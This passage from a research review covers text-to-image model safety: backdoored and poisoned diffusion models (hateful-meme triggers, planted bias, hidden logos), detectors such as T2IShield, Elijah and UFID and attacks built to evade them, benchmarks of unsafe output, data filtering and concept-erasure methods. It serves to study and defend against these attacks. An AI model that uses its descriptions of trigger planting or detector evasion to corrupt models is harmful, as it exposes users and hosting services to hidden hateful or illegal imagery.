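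Wu and colleagues reduced these side effects by adding a clean picture of a closely related concept to the training data. The distance then fell to 49.4, and prompts for dogs, airplanes and trucks gave normal pictures again, while "cat" still produced the meme. Clean pictures of an unrelated concept did not protect "dog", which supports their explanation that the side effects spread because concepts are similar. Quality tests on general prompts are therefore a weak safeguard against an attacker who takes this precaution.

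Safety filters may miss these pictures. Stable Diffusion's built-in checker classifies Pepe the Frog as safe, and a classifier that was over 90% accurate on unsafe images overall was only 44% accurate on hateful memes. Further training didn't reliably remove the problem. After the researchers fine-tuned a poisoned model on ten pictures of a cartoon car, its "cat" pictures were still more than 75% similar to the caricature. They recommend comparing outputs with known memes and retraining the model on harmful prompts that users report.

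Although the poisoned pictures were few, in the basic attack they made up the entire fine-tuning set, and the model was trained on each one 40 times. Twenty such pictures scattered across the web would be a tiny share of a base model's training data on cats, as the calculation for Nightshade showed. The evaluation relied entirely on software, so it did not measure how members of the targeted communities would perceive the pictures.

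### Planted bias and brand images

The same methods can deliberately plant a social bias. Struppek and colleagues altered an encoder so that prompts with the word "male" produced men with attributes the researchers had chosen. They showed example pictures but gave no success rates. A later paper by Ali Naseh and colleagues, *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (2024), focuses on this kind of attack.

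A planted bias could be harder to notice than a hateful meme, because no single picture looks wrong. An audit would miss the bias if it appears only with a trigger the auditor doesn't try. Even an auditor who finds a skewed mix of people can't easily tell whether someone planted the skew or the model learned it from web data.

The harm may also reach people who never see the generated images. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a developer who trains software to recognise facial expressions on generated faces. If an attacker has biased the image model, the recognition software could inherit the bias.

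An attacker could use the corner attack to insert a company's logo. In Lin and colleagues' test of BadT2I, pictures with the pasted image still showed 89.7% of what the prompt asked for, so users would get a mostly normal picture with an unwanted logo. But people would easily notice a logo in every picture, so the attack would stay hidden only if its trigger were rare.

### Unusual attention patterns

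Defences differ in the signal they look for and the access they need. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe *T2IShield* as the first detector of triggered prompts for text-to-image models. It uses the model's cross-attention maps, which normally differ from word to word. A trigger that takes over the whole picture makes the other words' maps look like its own.

The simpler of the two tests measures how much the maps differ from one another:

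$$F=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert M^{(i)}-\bar M\rVert$$

Here L is the number of tokens, M⁽ⁱ⁾ is the map for token i averaged over the sampling steps, M̄ is the average of the maps, and the double bars denote the square root of the summed squared differences. If F falls below a threshold, the software flags the prompt. The second test examines how the maps vary together, using a classifier trained on clean and triggered prompts.

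Wang and colleagues tested both on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion attacks, planting the latter in an add-on for the image network. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that contained a trigger, and recall is the share of triggered prompts that the test flagged.

| Test | Attack | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between maps | Rickrolling | 92.5% | 97.8% |
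| Difference between maps | VillanDiffusion | 66.1% | 95.8% |
| How maps vary together | Rickrolling | 96.6% | 85.8% |
| How maps vary together | VillanDiffusion | 80.2% | 95.0% |

These figures come from a test set with 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts. If the prompts for each attack were also split evenly between clean and triggered, a precision of 80.2% means the second test flagged about 23% of the clean prompts. At that rate, in a service where one prompt in a thousand contained a trigger, it would raise roughly 250 false alarms for every trigger it detected.

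T2IShield has a second stage that can discard some of these. It cuts a suspicious prompt in half, generates a picture from each half, and keeps the half whose picture resembles the original. Repeating this narrows the search to the trigger. On the researchers' GPU, the search took about 39 seconds, versus 14 to generate a picture, so running it on a quarter of all prompts would add a lot of computing time.

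T2IShield removes the trigger with methods designed for editing or erasing concepts. The better one reduced the attack's success from 97% to 1%, and the repaired model's pictures again resembled normal ones. Lin and colleagues could not confirm this when they applied T2IShield to the five attacks that swap a dog for a cat. Attack success fell to zero, but so did accuracy on ordinary prompts. Either the repair ruined the models or something went wrong in the test.

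The signal also depends on the attack. Lin and colleagues saw the unusual pattern clearly when a trigger replaced the whole picture, but not with EvilEdit, where each word kept a distinct attention map. For a transformer like Stable Diffusion 3, a detector would have to extract comparable maps from the shared attention layers.

### Recovering the trigger

Elijah, the defence by An and colleagues, looks for triggers in the starting noise and needs the model's weights. It relies on a side effect of the attack. For a backdoor to work, the model has to carry a shift caused by the trigger from one denoising step to the next. The software therefore searches for a pattern τ that produces such a shift at the first step of generation:

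$$\min_{\tau}\ \left\lVert\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\tau,T)\right]-\lambda\tau\,\right\rVert$$

Here ε is random noise, T is the noisiest step, ε_θ is the network's noise prediction and λ sets the expected size of the shift. The search works without training pictures or knowledge of the attacker's target. The software then adds the recovered pattern to several noise samples and generates a picture from each. A backdoored model produces nearly identical pictures, while a clean one usually produces different and often poor ones. The researchers remove the backdoor by retraining the model to respond to the pattern as it would to ordinary noise.

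An and colleagues tested 151 clean and 296 backdoored models and report nearly 100% detection accuracy, with the backdoor's effect reduced almost to zero. Lin and colleagues found less consistent results when they tested removal. Removal worked against BadDiffusion, barely changed the output of TrojDiff, and had no measurable effect on InviBackdoor, a later attack whose noise trigger is hard to see. A defence that searches the starting noise also cannot find a trigger in the prompt.

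### Changing the input

*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence for people who can only send inputs to a model and see its pictures. The method makes small changes to an input, generates a picture from each version and measures how similar the pictures are. High similarity is a sign of a trigger, because a triggered model tends to keep producing the attacker's target, whereas normal pictures vary. The method works for both noise and text triggers, but the service has to generate several pictures to check one request.

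This signal should be strongest when the target is a fixed picture, since a trigger that only swaps a dog for a cat still lets the rest of the scene vary. *PEPPER* (2025) makes a related point in its review of existing defences, saying that they struggle to cover different kinds of attack at once.

Attackers can also design a backdoor to evade a particular defence. *Trigger without Trace* (2025) reviews T2IShield and UFID and then presents an attack meant to be stealthier. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) describes one such attack, IBA, which leaves fewer traces in the meaning of the pictures and in the model's internal responses while keeping a high success rate. T2IShield's detection rates were measured on attacks that were not designed to avoid it, so they would probably be lower against a determined attacker.

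Another option is to disrupt triggers without first detecting them. Oscar Chew and colleagues proposed replacing words with synonyms or changing individual characters in every prompt. Lin and colleagues tested only the synonym version on the dog-to-cat attacks. It cut Textual Inversion's success rate by 49 percentage points and EvilEdit's by 16, but slightly raised Rickrolling's and doubled BadT2I's. Replacing look-alike letters with Latin ones would be a more suitable defence against Rickrolling. Changing every prompt can also worsen the images produced from prompts without triggers, as *Trigger without Trace* points out.

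### Which attacks are realistic

Shared models are the most practical route for attackers. People download models and add-ons from public platforms such as Hugging Face and Civitai, where anyone can upload a file. Many add-ons are LoRA files, small sets of extra weights that give a base model a new style or character, and a user may combine several from strangers. Planting a backdoor this way doesn't require corrupting a billion-image dataset and takes from seconds to hours on ordinary research hardware.

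Research on adapter-based attacks is still limited. *BadBlocks* (2025) lists them among the areas that researchers have not explored enough, but by September 2026 the tests in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* included one such attack, the MasqLoRA backdoor from that year.

There is less evidence that anyone has used these attacks. Wu and colleagues cite a real incident, but it involved a language model that someone had altered to state a false fact and uploaded to Hugging Face. The scenarios for image models are hypothetical. For example, An and colleagues imagine a start-up that downloads a backdoored model, builds a paid service on it and then faces prosecution for illegal pictures.

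An attacker also needs a reason to use a backdoor. Someone who runs an open model can already get forbidden pictures from it, so a trigger gives them nothing new. A backdoor is more useful against a company that hosts the model for others, because the attacker can send the trigger and publicise the result. To harm ordinary users, the attacker has to get the trigger into their prompts or choose words that users already type. Wu and colleagues' attack uses words that users already type, which makes it more plausible than one that depends on an unusual text character, but also easier to discover once users complain.

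Outsourced training is also a plausible route, since the contractor controls the whole run and can return a backdoored model that passes the client's quality tests. Poisoning a large base model through the open web is the least plausible route for a precise backdoor, because the attacker cannot control the training loss and doesn't know which images will survive filtering.

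## How often image models produce unsafe pictures

Many open image models will draw something violent or sexual when a user asks, even without a backdoor. *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023) was an early attempt to measure how often this happens. Yiting Qu and colleagues defined five kinds of unsafe picture (sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political) and tested Stable Diffusion, Latent Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and DALL-E mini. They used three sets of harmful prompts from the message board 4chan and from Lexica, a website of user-written prompts, and a fourth set of harmless captions of everyday photographs. They generated about 17,000 images and built a classifier to label them.

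In a summary of *On the Generation of Unsafe Images and Hateful Memes From Text-To-Image Models* (2023), Qu reports that 15.83% to 50.56% of the images from harmful prompts were unsafe, compared with 0.5% from harmless ones. Across all prompts, the average was 14.56%. Stable Diffusion had the highest rate of the four models, at 18.92%, and DALL-E 2 the lowest, at 7.16%. These overall figures depend on how many harmless prompts the researchers included. Qu describes all four models as open source, but OpenAI never released the weights of DALL-E 2, so the version tested was presumably a public re-creation.

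Qu considers even a 0.5% rate of unsafe pictures a significant risk, because so many people use these models. But a classifier that mislabels one in 200 harmless pictures as unsafe could account for most of a rate that low.

### What goes into an unsafe rate

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, define the rate as a probability:

$$q = \Pr_{t\sim\pi,\; y\sim f(\cdot\mid t)}\left[\,G(y)=1\,\right]$$

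Here t is a prompt drawn from a prompt set π, y is a picture that the model f generates from t, and G is a detector that returns 1 for an unsafe picture. Two papers can report very different rates for the same model f because they use a different π or G.

The best-known prompt set is I2P, which Patrick Schramowski and colleagues compiled from about 4,700 Lexica prompts in seven categories. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several sets by the share of generated images that were risky. The share was 32.0% for I2P, 45.5% for the Unsafe Diffusion prompts and 74.1% for the paper's own set. Switching from I2P to the T2I-RiskyPrompt set can therefore more than double the measured rate for the same model.

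Much of this difference comes from how the prompts were selected. Zhang and colleagues kept only prompts that had already produced the intended content in a trial. Six-CD, another prompt set, keeps a prompt only if at least four of five pictures are unsafe, according to the benchmark review in *InGuard* (2026). Selected prompts waste fewer images when researchers test a defence, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often users get unsafe pictures, because the selection removes prompts that produce unsafe pictures less reliably.

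NudeNet and Q16 detect different kinds of unsafe content, so a study that used only one would miss much of what the other finds. NudeNet detects exposed body parts, but not bloody wounds or hateful symbols. Q16, a classifier built on CLIP, covers a wider range of offensive content but is weak on nudity. When Zhang and colleagues used Q16 to screen Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures, the success rate of prompts for bloody content fell from 68% to 18%, but the rate for explicit pornography fell only from 98% to 83%.

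More recent studies use a multimodal model to check pictures against a written safety policy. The results also vary from model to model. Friedrich and colleagues ran three multimodal models and Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker over 7.94 million computer-generated training pictures and 1.5 million real photographs from the web.

| Detector | Generated pictures labelled unsafe | Real photographs labelled unsafe |
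|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.21% | 0.94% |
| ShieldGemma | 1.72% | 1.07% |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 2.43% | 1.18% |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 12.76% | 3.38% |

How researchers combine detectors can matter even more. Among the generated pictures that LlavaGuard classified as safe, at least one of the other three detectors flagged 14.7%, at least two flagged 1.0%, and all three flagged 0.1%. Counting any single flag would therefore report over a hundred times as many unsafe pictures among these pictures as requiring all three detectors to agree.

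A detector's accuracy on its own test data is a poor guide to its accuracy on other data. In *T2ISafety*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured detectors by their F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. The Unsafe Diffusion classifier scored 0.94 on its own dataset but 0.18 on SMID, a collection of real images that people had rated for morality. Part of that drop comes from a different definition of "unsafe", since an immoral scene need not be violent or sexual.

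Researchers also have to decide what to do with several pictures from one prompt. Zhang and colleagues generate two and count the prompt as a success if either is risky. If each picture independently has probability p of being risky, the reported rate is

$$1-(1-p)^2$$

At p = 0.5 this gives 75%. The difference shrinks if a prompt tends to produce the same result each time.

These choices can produce a wide range of figures for a single model. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on one prompt set and reported four unsafe rates, from 24% to 82%. Reducing the number of sampling steps from 28 to 16, as users may do for speed, raised each rate by 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points.

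### Two benchmarks and their conflicting rankings

Li and colleagues presented T2ISafety, a set of 2,669 test prompts, at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025. Of these prompts, 1,787 test for toxicity, 646 for privacy and 236 for fairness. Toxicity covers sexual content, hate, humiliation, violence, illegal activity and disturbing scenes. Most of the prompts come from public collections. Software removed duplicates, and language models sorted the rest by category. Ten people labelled 68,000 images, which the researchers used to train and test their own detector, ImageGuard.

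They tested twelve diffusion models and three multimodal models that can also interpret images. On toxicity prompts, the share of unsafe pictures ranged from 17.4% for SDXL to 63.7% for VILA-U, one of the multimodal models. SDXL-Turbo, a version of SDXL designed to generate images in very few steps, reached 48.9%. On privacy prompts (for public figures, identity documents and other people's intellectual property), Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest unsafe share, at 66.0%.

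T2I-RiskyPrompt has 6,432 prompts in fourteen categories, including company logos, copyrighted cartoon characters and political figures. To build it, Zhang and colleagues collected 12,251 prompts and had GPT-4o rewrite them in clearer language. They then removed near-duplicates, tried the rest on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and discarded those whose pictures lacked the intended content. To judge each picture, they gave a small multimodal model a description of the risky element to look for, and they report that it was 91.8% accurate.

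The two benchmarks have four models in common.

| Model | Unsafe images, T2ISafety toxicity prompts | Successful prompts, T2I-RiskyPrompt |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 43.2% | 79.0% |
| SDXL | 17.4% | 82.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 40.0% | 92.3% |
| PixArt-α | 49.9% | 77.4% |

Of the four models, PixArt-α produces unsafe images most often on T2ISafety and least often on T2I-RiskyPrompt. SDXL's rate is less than half of Stable Diffusion 1.4's on T2ISafety but slightly higher on T2I-RiskyPrompt. The benchmarks' different categories explain some of this, but not the size of SDXL's gap, since its rate on T2ISafety's privacy prompts was also only 32.8%.

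A more likely explanation is that T2I-RiskyPrompt partly measures how well a model follows instructions. The prompts are clear, and a picture counts as unsafe only if it contains a specific element, so a model that draws the scene badly is rated safe. For example, prompts for logos produced unsafe pictures 73.7% of the time with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 98.2% with Stable Diffusion 3, which is much better at drawing text. Zhang and colleagues give the same explanation and conclude that more capable models are riskier. But they also used Stable Diffusion 3 to select the prompts, which partly explains why that model had the highest rate. HiDream-I1 wasn't used in the selection and still had a rate of 90.3%.

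Results also vary widely between categories, which averages don't show. PixArt-α produced explicit pornography for only 20.8% of the relevant prompts, compared with 97.6% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but it was riskier on weapons, blood and disturbing scenes. Zhang and colleagues infer that developers have concentrated on preventing pornography. The researchers also tested nine defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4. None worked well across all categories, and stronger protection usually reduced picture quality.

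Friedrich and colleagues found a similar trend in 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe pictures rose by about six percentage points per year. Hate and self-harm rose fastest, while nudity stayed flat. They caution that the measured rate could rise just because models got better at drawing, even if developers had not relaxed their safeguards. Li and colleagues also found that newer versions were not reliably safer.

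### Models that people actually download

Benchmarks usually cover about a dozen well-known models, but public platforms host thousands of modified versions. *Open Models, Open Risks* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested over 200 text-to-image models from Hugging Face with three kinds of jailbreak. Its results therefore show how well models resist attack, whereas T2ISafety and the main tests in T2I-RiskyPrompt used plain requests.

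Han and colleagues found that the usual practice of counting every picture a detector flags substantially overstates the risk. Some flagged pictures no longer matched the attacker's request, and others were too distorted to be convincing. Their stricter measure, Advanced ASR, counts a picture only if it is unsafe, matches the request and looks plausible.

By this measure, many modified models remained fairly safe without added safeguards. Others were high-risk, including some that their makers openly advertised for sexual content and some that seemed harmless until the researchers tested them. The team reported the worst cases to Hugging Face. A model's description is evidently a poor guide to its behaviour. Testing the model it was built from is also a poor guide, as it is for bias.

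### Filtering the training data

Developers can remove unsafe pictures before training, so the model has fewer examples to learn from. Comparing versions of Stable Diffusion gives a rough test of this. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) compared versions 1.5, 2.1 and SDXL, and found that version 1.5, trained on unfiltered data, consistently produced many unsafe pictures. Stability AI strictly filtered pornography from the training data for version 2.0. It then made version 2.1 by training that model further with a much more lenient filter, according to *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023).

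Stable Diffusion 2.1 handled explicit sexual words better than 1.5 but still drew nude women when a prompt only named certain artistic styles. The model had apparently learned to associate art with nudity, and a pornography filter would leave many paintings in the training data. SDXL was much safer, especially on explicit content. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* found that filtering of other harmful material remained underdeveloped. This may be why the share of unsafe images on T2ISafety, which covers six kinds of toxicity, fell only from 47.3% for version 1.5 to 40.9% for 2.1.

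These versions also differ in architecture, text encoder and training time, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of filtering. Friedrich and colleagues controlled for these differences by training the same 1.2-billion-parameter flow-matching transformer several times on about eight million generated pictures, changing only the share of unsafe ones. They tested each model on 9,000 prompts for unsafe content and 1,000 harmless prompts, and used LlavaGuard to judge the images.

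| Unsafe pictures in training data | Unsafe output, all prompts | Unsafe output, harmful prompts | Unsafe output, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5.0% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

Filtering clearly reduced unsafe output without measurably worsening image quality. The share of unsafe pictures in the training set mattered more than their number. When the researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a set of one million instead of eight million, unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The effect was strongest for nudity and sexual content. The researchers found no significant relationship for hate and self-harm, perhaps because those depend more on context than on how a particular object looks.

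The paper describes 20.6% unsafe output from 1.2% unsafe training data as a 17-fold amplification. That comparison means little, because nine out of ten test prompts asked for unsafe content, and the model trained without any unsafe pictures still had a rate of 16.6%. If only one prompt in a hundred were harmful, its rate would be about 1.4%. Most of the flagged pictures would then come from harmless prompts, where the researchers attribute the flags to detector error.

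A surprising amount of unsafe output remained after filtering. Unsafe training pictures that the filter missed explain little of it, since removing every picture flagged by any of the four detectors lowered the rate only to 13.6%. Training on 1.5 million filtered real photographs instead of generated pictures raised the rate to 23.1%. Replacing the text encoder with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to disregard unsafe concepts, reduced it to 9.6%. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the image network can combine harmless elements into an unsafe scene. For example, a model trained on separate pictures of people, kitchens and knives may still be able to draw a stabbing.

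Later training can undo much of the benefit. When the researchers fine-tuned the cleanest model on about 3,000 attractive pictures that all four detectors classified as safe, its unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suggest that the model became better at drawing realistic pictures in general, including unsafe ones. The experiment covers one family of models. Felix Friedrich, who also led the Fair Diffusion study, works at Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX and supplied some of the computing resources.

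Child sexual abuse material is a separate problem because it is illegal and no proportion of it is acceptable. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) cites its discovery in LAION-5B as a reason to select training data more carefully. The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, does not change models already trained on the original, such as Stable Diffusion. Benchmark unsafe rates do not measure how often a model could produce such material. Friedrich and colleagues stress that they did not, and legally could not, train or test on this material.

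### Misuse outside the laboratory

A model's score on a benchmark does not determine how many people misuse it. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) counted the search results for "nsfw", "nude" and "naked" for each generation of Stable Diffusion. Versions 1.x had at least 179,345 results and SDXL had more than 300,000, but versions 2.x had 128. Users had found version 2.0 unhelpful for sexual content. The paper reports a strong association between filtering and reduced misuse, but adds that architecture and users' preferences may also have contributed.

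SDXL produced the fewest unsafe pictures in T2ISafety but had the most sexual content in this search, possibly because T2ISafety tested the original model, while users can fine-tune it on sexual pictures and share the result. SDXL is also popular, so even a small proportion of misuse would produce many results. A low unsafe rate for a model with open weights is therefore only limited evidence that people won't make unsafe pictures with it.

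Misuse takes little technical skill. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) shows that a single open-weight language model can turn any collection of neutral text into harmful prompts, without testing the image model first or tuning the prompts to evade its safeguards. It also cites a study that found that a significant portion of the images and models shared on Civitai was sexual or abusive.

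In the winter of 2025–26, people on the social network X used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people. They asked in plain language for an edited version of someone's photograph, for example with the person in a bikini, and Grok produced it. The service allowed these requests, so users needed no technical attack, and better resistance to jailbreaks would not have prevented the images.

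The benchmarks above would largely miss this kind of abuse. They start from text prompts and score the finished picture, but the harm depends on who is in the picture and whether they agreed to it. For example, NudeNet might well pass both a generated picture of a fictional woman in a bikini, which is usually harmless, and the same picture made from a classmate's photograph, which is not.

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026 and adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The bans apply from 2 December 2026.

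## Removing a concept from a trained model

Filtering the training data changes an existing model only if the developer retrains it. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data, which took about 150,000 GPU-hours and had mixed success. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues ran the I2P prompts through versions 1.4 and 2.0 (*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, 2023). A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0.

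Developers also keep receiving removal requests after training. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) argue that creators should be able to withdraw their work from a model at any time, and that retraining for each request would take too much computation. Most erasure methods therefore change some weights of the finished model, which takes seconds or minutes per concept. They target a concept rather than specific training pictures, because nobody could list every picture from which the model learned Van Gogh's style.

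### Reversing the guidance

ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), the method that Gandikota and colleagues introduced, needs only the name of the concept. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model draws picture x, and P(c|x) the probability that x shows concept c. The goal is a new model with

$$P_{\text{new}}(x)\propto\frac{P(x)}{P(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The more clearly a picture shows the concept, the less likely it becomes, and the number η sets how strong this effect is. Bayes' rule replaces P(c|x) with P(x|c)P(c)/P(x). Taking the logarithm and then the gradient with respect to x removes P(c), which does not depend on the picture:

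$$\nabla\log P_{\text{new}}(x)=\nabla\log P(x)-\eta\left[\nabla\log P(x\mid c)-\nabla\log P(x)\right]$$

Each gradient points towards more probable pictures. At a given noise level, a diffusion model's noise prediction is proportional to this gradient with the sign reversed, so the same combination applies to the predictions:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)\right]$$

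Here θ* stands for the original weights, which stay frozen. The formula is classifier-free guidance with a negative scale, s = −η.

Training changes a copy of the model and keeps the original frozen. The software partly denoises a latent with the copy, using the concept's name as the prompt. Next, it runs the original on that latent twice, with the prompt and without, to compute the target. It then adjusts the copy to reduce the squared distance between the target and the copy's prediction for that prompt. Gandikota and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times, with one latent each time and no training pictures.

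Suppose one number in the noise prediction is 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "Van Gogh". At η = 1, the target for that prompt is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. If the prediction without a prompt stays at 0.2, the difference that guidance amplifies is −0.3 instead of 0.3, so typing the artist's name pushes the picture away from his style. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark of erasure methods, describes ESD as mapping a concept to the empty prompt, but that is exact only at η = 0.

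The effect of erasure depends on which weights are changed as well as on the target concept. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so it mainly affects prompts that name the concept. ESD-u changes all the other layers of the U-Net and removes the concept more broadly. Erasing Van Gogh with ESD-u also removed traces of his style from pictures in the styles of other artists, while ESD-x left those pictures mostly unchanged. The researchers prefer ESD-u for nudity because many prompts that produce nude pictures never mention it.

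With ESD-u at η = 1, the number of I2P pictures with exposed body parts fell by 83%, from 796 to 134, and a classifier's accuracy on generated pictures of ordinary objects fell by 7%. Raising η to 10 increased the reduction in nudity by only nine percentage points, to 92%, but accuracy on objects then fell by 34%.

For artistic styles, 13 people rated on a five-point scale how likely a picture was to be by the same artist as five real works. Imitations from the unedited model averaged 3.21, and those from ESD-x averaged 1.12. Even the artists' real works averaged 3.85, so style is hard to judge.

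### Choosing what to draw instead

The ESD target tells the model what to avoid but not what to draw in its place. In Concept Ablation, the method by Kumari and colleagues, the developer chooses a harmless substitute, called the anchor. For Grumpy Cat, a cat famous from internet memes, the anchor is "cat". The method trains the model to make the same prediction for both prompts:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\,w_t\,\lVert \mathrm{sg}[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,a)]-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)\rVert\,\right]$$

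Here *a* is a prompt with the anchor concept, *c* is the same prompt with the erased concept, and *w_t* is a weight for each noise level. *sg* keeps the anchor's prediction fixed during training, so only the prediction for Grumpy Cat changes. The researchers had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats, generated 1,000 pictures from them, and replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts. Because the word "cat" appears in both prompts, they also kept training on ordinary cat pictures with the usual loss. The procedure takes about five minutes.

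One simpler approach raised the usual training loss on pictures of Grumpy Cat, which damaged related concepts. Another paired the caption "Grumpy Cat" with pictures of random cats. This is the mislabelling attack from the Nightshade study, except that the developer carries it out on purpose. It worked, but it took longer and did more damage to related concepts than matching the predictions.

When the researchers changed only the vectors of the words in the prompt, a small spelling mistake could bring the concept back. Changing the cross-attention weights kept the concept erased despite such mistakes, but did slightly more damage to related concepts.

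An anchor makes the result more predictable, but someone has to choose a suitable one. *All but One* (2023), a paper on a competing method, finds that ESD tends to turn the erased concept into something unrelated, and that the effect of an anchor leaks into nearby concepts.

### Solving for new weights

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced training with a single calculation, in a method called UCE. UCE computes new versions of the key and value matrices in each cross-attention layer. W stands for either matrix, and its output for a token's vector c is Wc. The developer supplies a set E of concepts to erase, each with a new output v, and a set P of concepts to preserve. For a style, v is typically the old output for a general word such as "art". The new matrix minimises

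$$\sum_{i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i\rVert^2+\sum_{j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}\,c_j\rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

$$W\left(\sum_{i\in E}c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{j\in P}c_jc_j^{\top}\right)=\sum_{i\in E}v_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{j\in P}W_{\text{old}}\,c_jc_j^{\top}$$

and multiplying both sides by the inverse of the bracket gives W.

A case with two-number vectors shows what this does. Let the old matrix be the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged. The concept to erase is c = (1, 0), its new output is v = (0, 1), and the concept to preserve is p = (0.6, 0.8). Then

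$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\1.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\1&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix W sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged, so the edit meets both conditions exactly. But W also moves a third concept that is on neither list, from q = (0.8, 0.6) to (0.45, 0.95).

This happens because q equals 0.35c + 0.75p, and a matrix acts on each part separately. The part of q that lies along c therefore moves to v along with c. Protecting p does not fully protect q from this collateral damage, even though q is much closer to p than to c. Adding q to the preserved list would not solve the problem, because no 2 × 2 matrix can satisfy all three conditions. The calculation would produce a compromise in which the erased concept partly survives.

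Stable Diffusion 1.4 has more room because its token vectors contain 768 numbers. When the lists are short, the bracketed matrix in the equation has no inverse, so practical versions add a third term to the objective, which also helps preserve other concepts. *Empty SPACE* (2026), a later method based on UCE, includes this term.

The conditions start to conflict when the lists are long. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some from the model and preserved the rest. After they erased 100, the Fréchet inception distance on everyday captions had barely changed, from 14.5 in the original model to 15.1. After they erased 500, it was 72.4, and the pictures no longer matched their prompts well.

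The researchers also compared UCE with ESD-u on ten kinds of object, erasing one at a time without a list of concepts to preserve. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the requested object.

| Erased object | It is still recognised: original | ESD-u | UCE | The other nine are recognised: original | ESD-u | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 73.8% | 54.2% | 8.4% | 78.7% | 71.6% | 80.2% |
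| French horn | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 75.8% | 49.4% | 77.0% |
| Cassette player | 15.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 85.1% | 64.5% | 90.3% |
| Average of all ten | 78.2% | 12.6% | 2.6% | 78.2% | 63.2% | 79.8% |

UCE did better on both counts and took less than a minute. The cassette player is a poor test of erasure because the original model could hardly draw one. ESD-u reduced nudity more than UCE did, by 64% compared with 49%, as one would expect if much of the nudity comes from prompts that never name it.

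UCE can also reduce bias by setting the new output for "doctor" to a mixture that includes gender words. Across 35 professions, the average gap between the shares of men and women fell from 0.67 to 0.22. Shen and colleagues found no such improvement when they tested closed-form editing for gender and race together.

### Erasing a hundred concepts

Editing the vector for one word may leave the concept in the rest of the prompt, because the text encoder mixes information between words. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the vector for "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, and Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy.

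MACE therefore starts with the words around the concept's name. To erase "airplane", it uses a calculation like UCE's to change the other words' keys and values to what they would be if the prompt said "sky" instead. It then generates eight pictures of each concept, marks the region that shows the concept, and trains a separate LoRA for each concept to reduce the attention between that region and the concept's name.

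This training concentrates on the later denoising steps. The early steps determine only that the picture will show a face, and the person's identity appears later. Changing the early steps to erase Bill Clinton could therefore damage pictures of Bill Murray, who shares his first name.

Finally, another least-squares calculation merges the LoRAs into one matrix whose output for each concept should be as close as possible to that of the concept's own LoRA. Lu and colleagues tested this by erasing 100 celebrities and running a face-recognition program on pictures of 100 others. The program recognised 93.9% of the pictures from the original model, but only 32.2% when the LoRAs were merged by weighted average, without the focus on later steps. The least-squares merge raised this to 61.8%, and adding the focus on later steps raised it to 84.6%. The program still recognised 4.3% of the pictures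 of erased celebrities.

Lu and colleagues also tested the erasure of single objects. They checked whether the model still generated the erased object, whether synonyms could still produce it, and whether the model could still generate nine other objects. The table gives the share of pictures that CLIP classified as the requested object, averaged over ten erased objects.

| Method | Erased object | Its synonyms | Other objects |
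|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6% | 83.6% | 98.6% |
| Concept Ablation | 98.3% | 83.4% | 98.6% |
| ESD-x | 26.9% | 31.6% | 97.3% |
| ESD-u | 18.3% | 16.3% | 86.8% |
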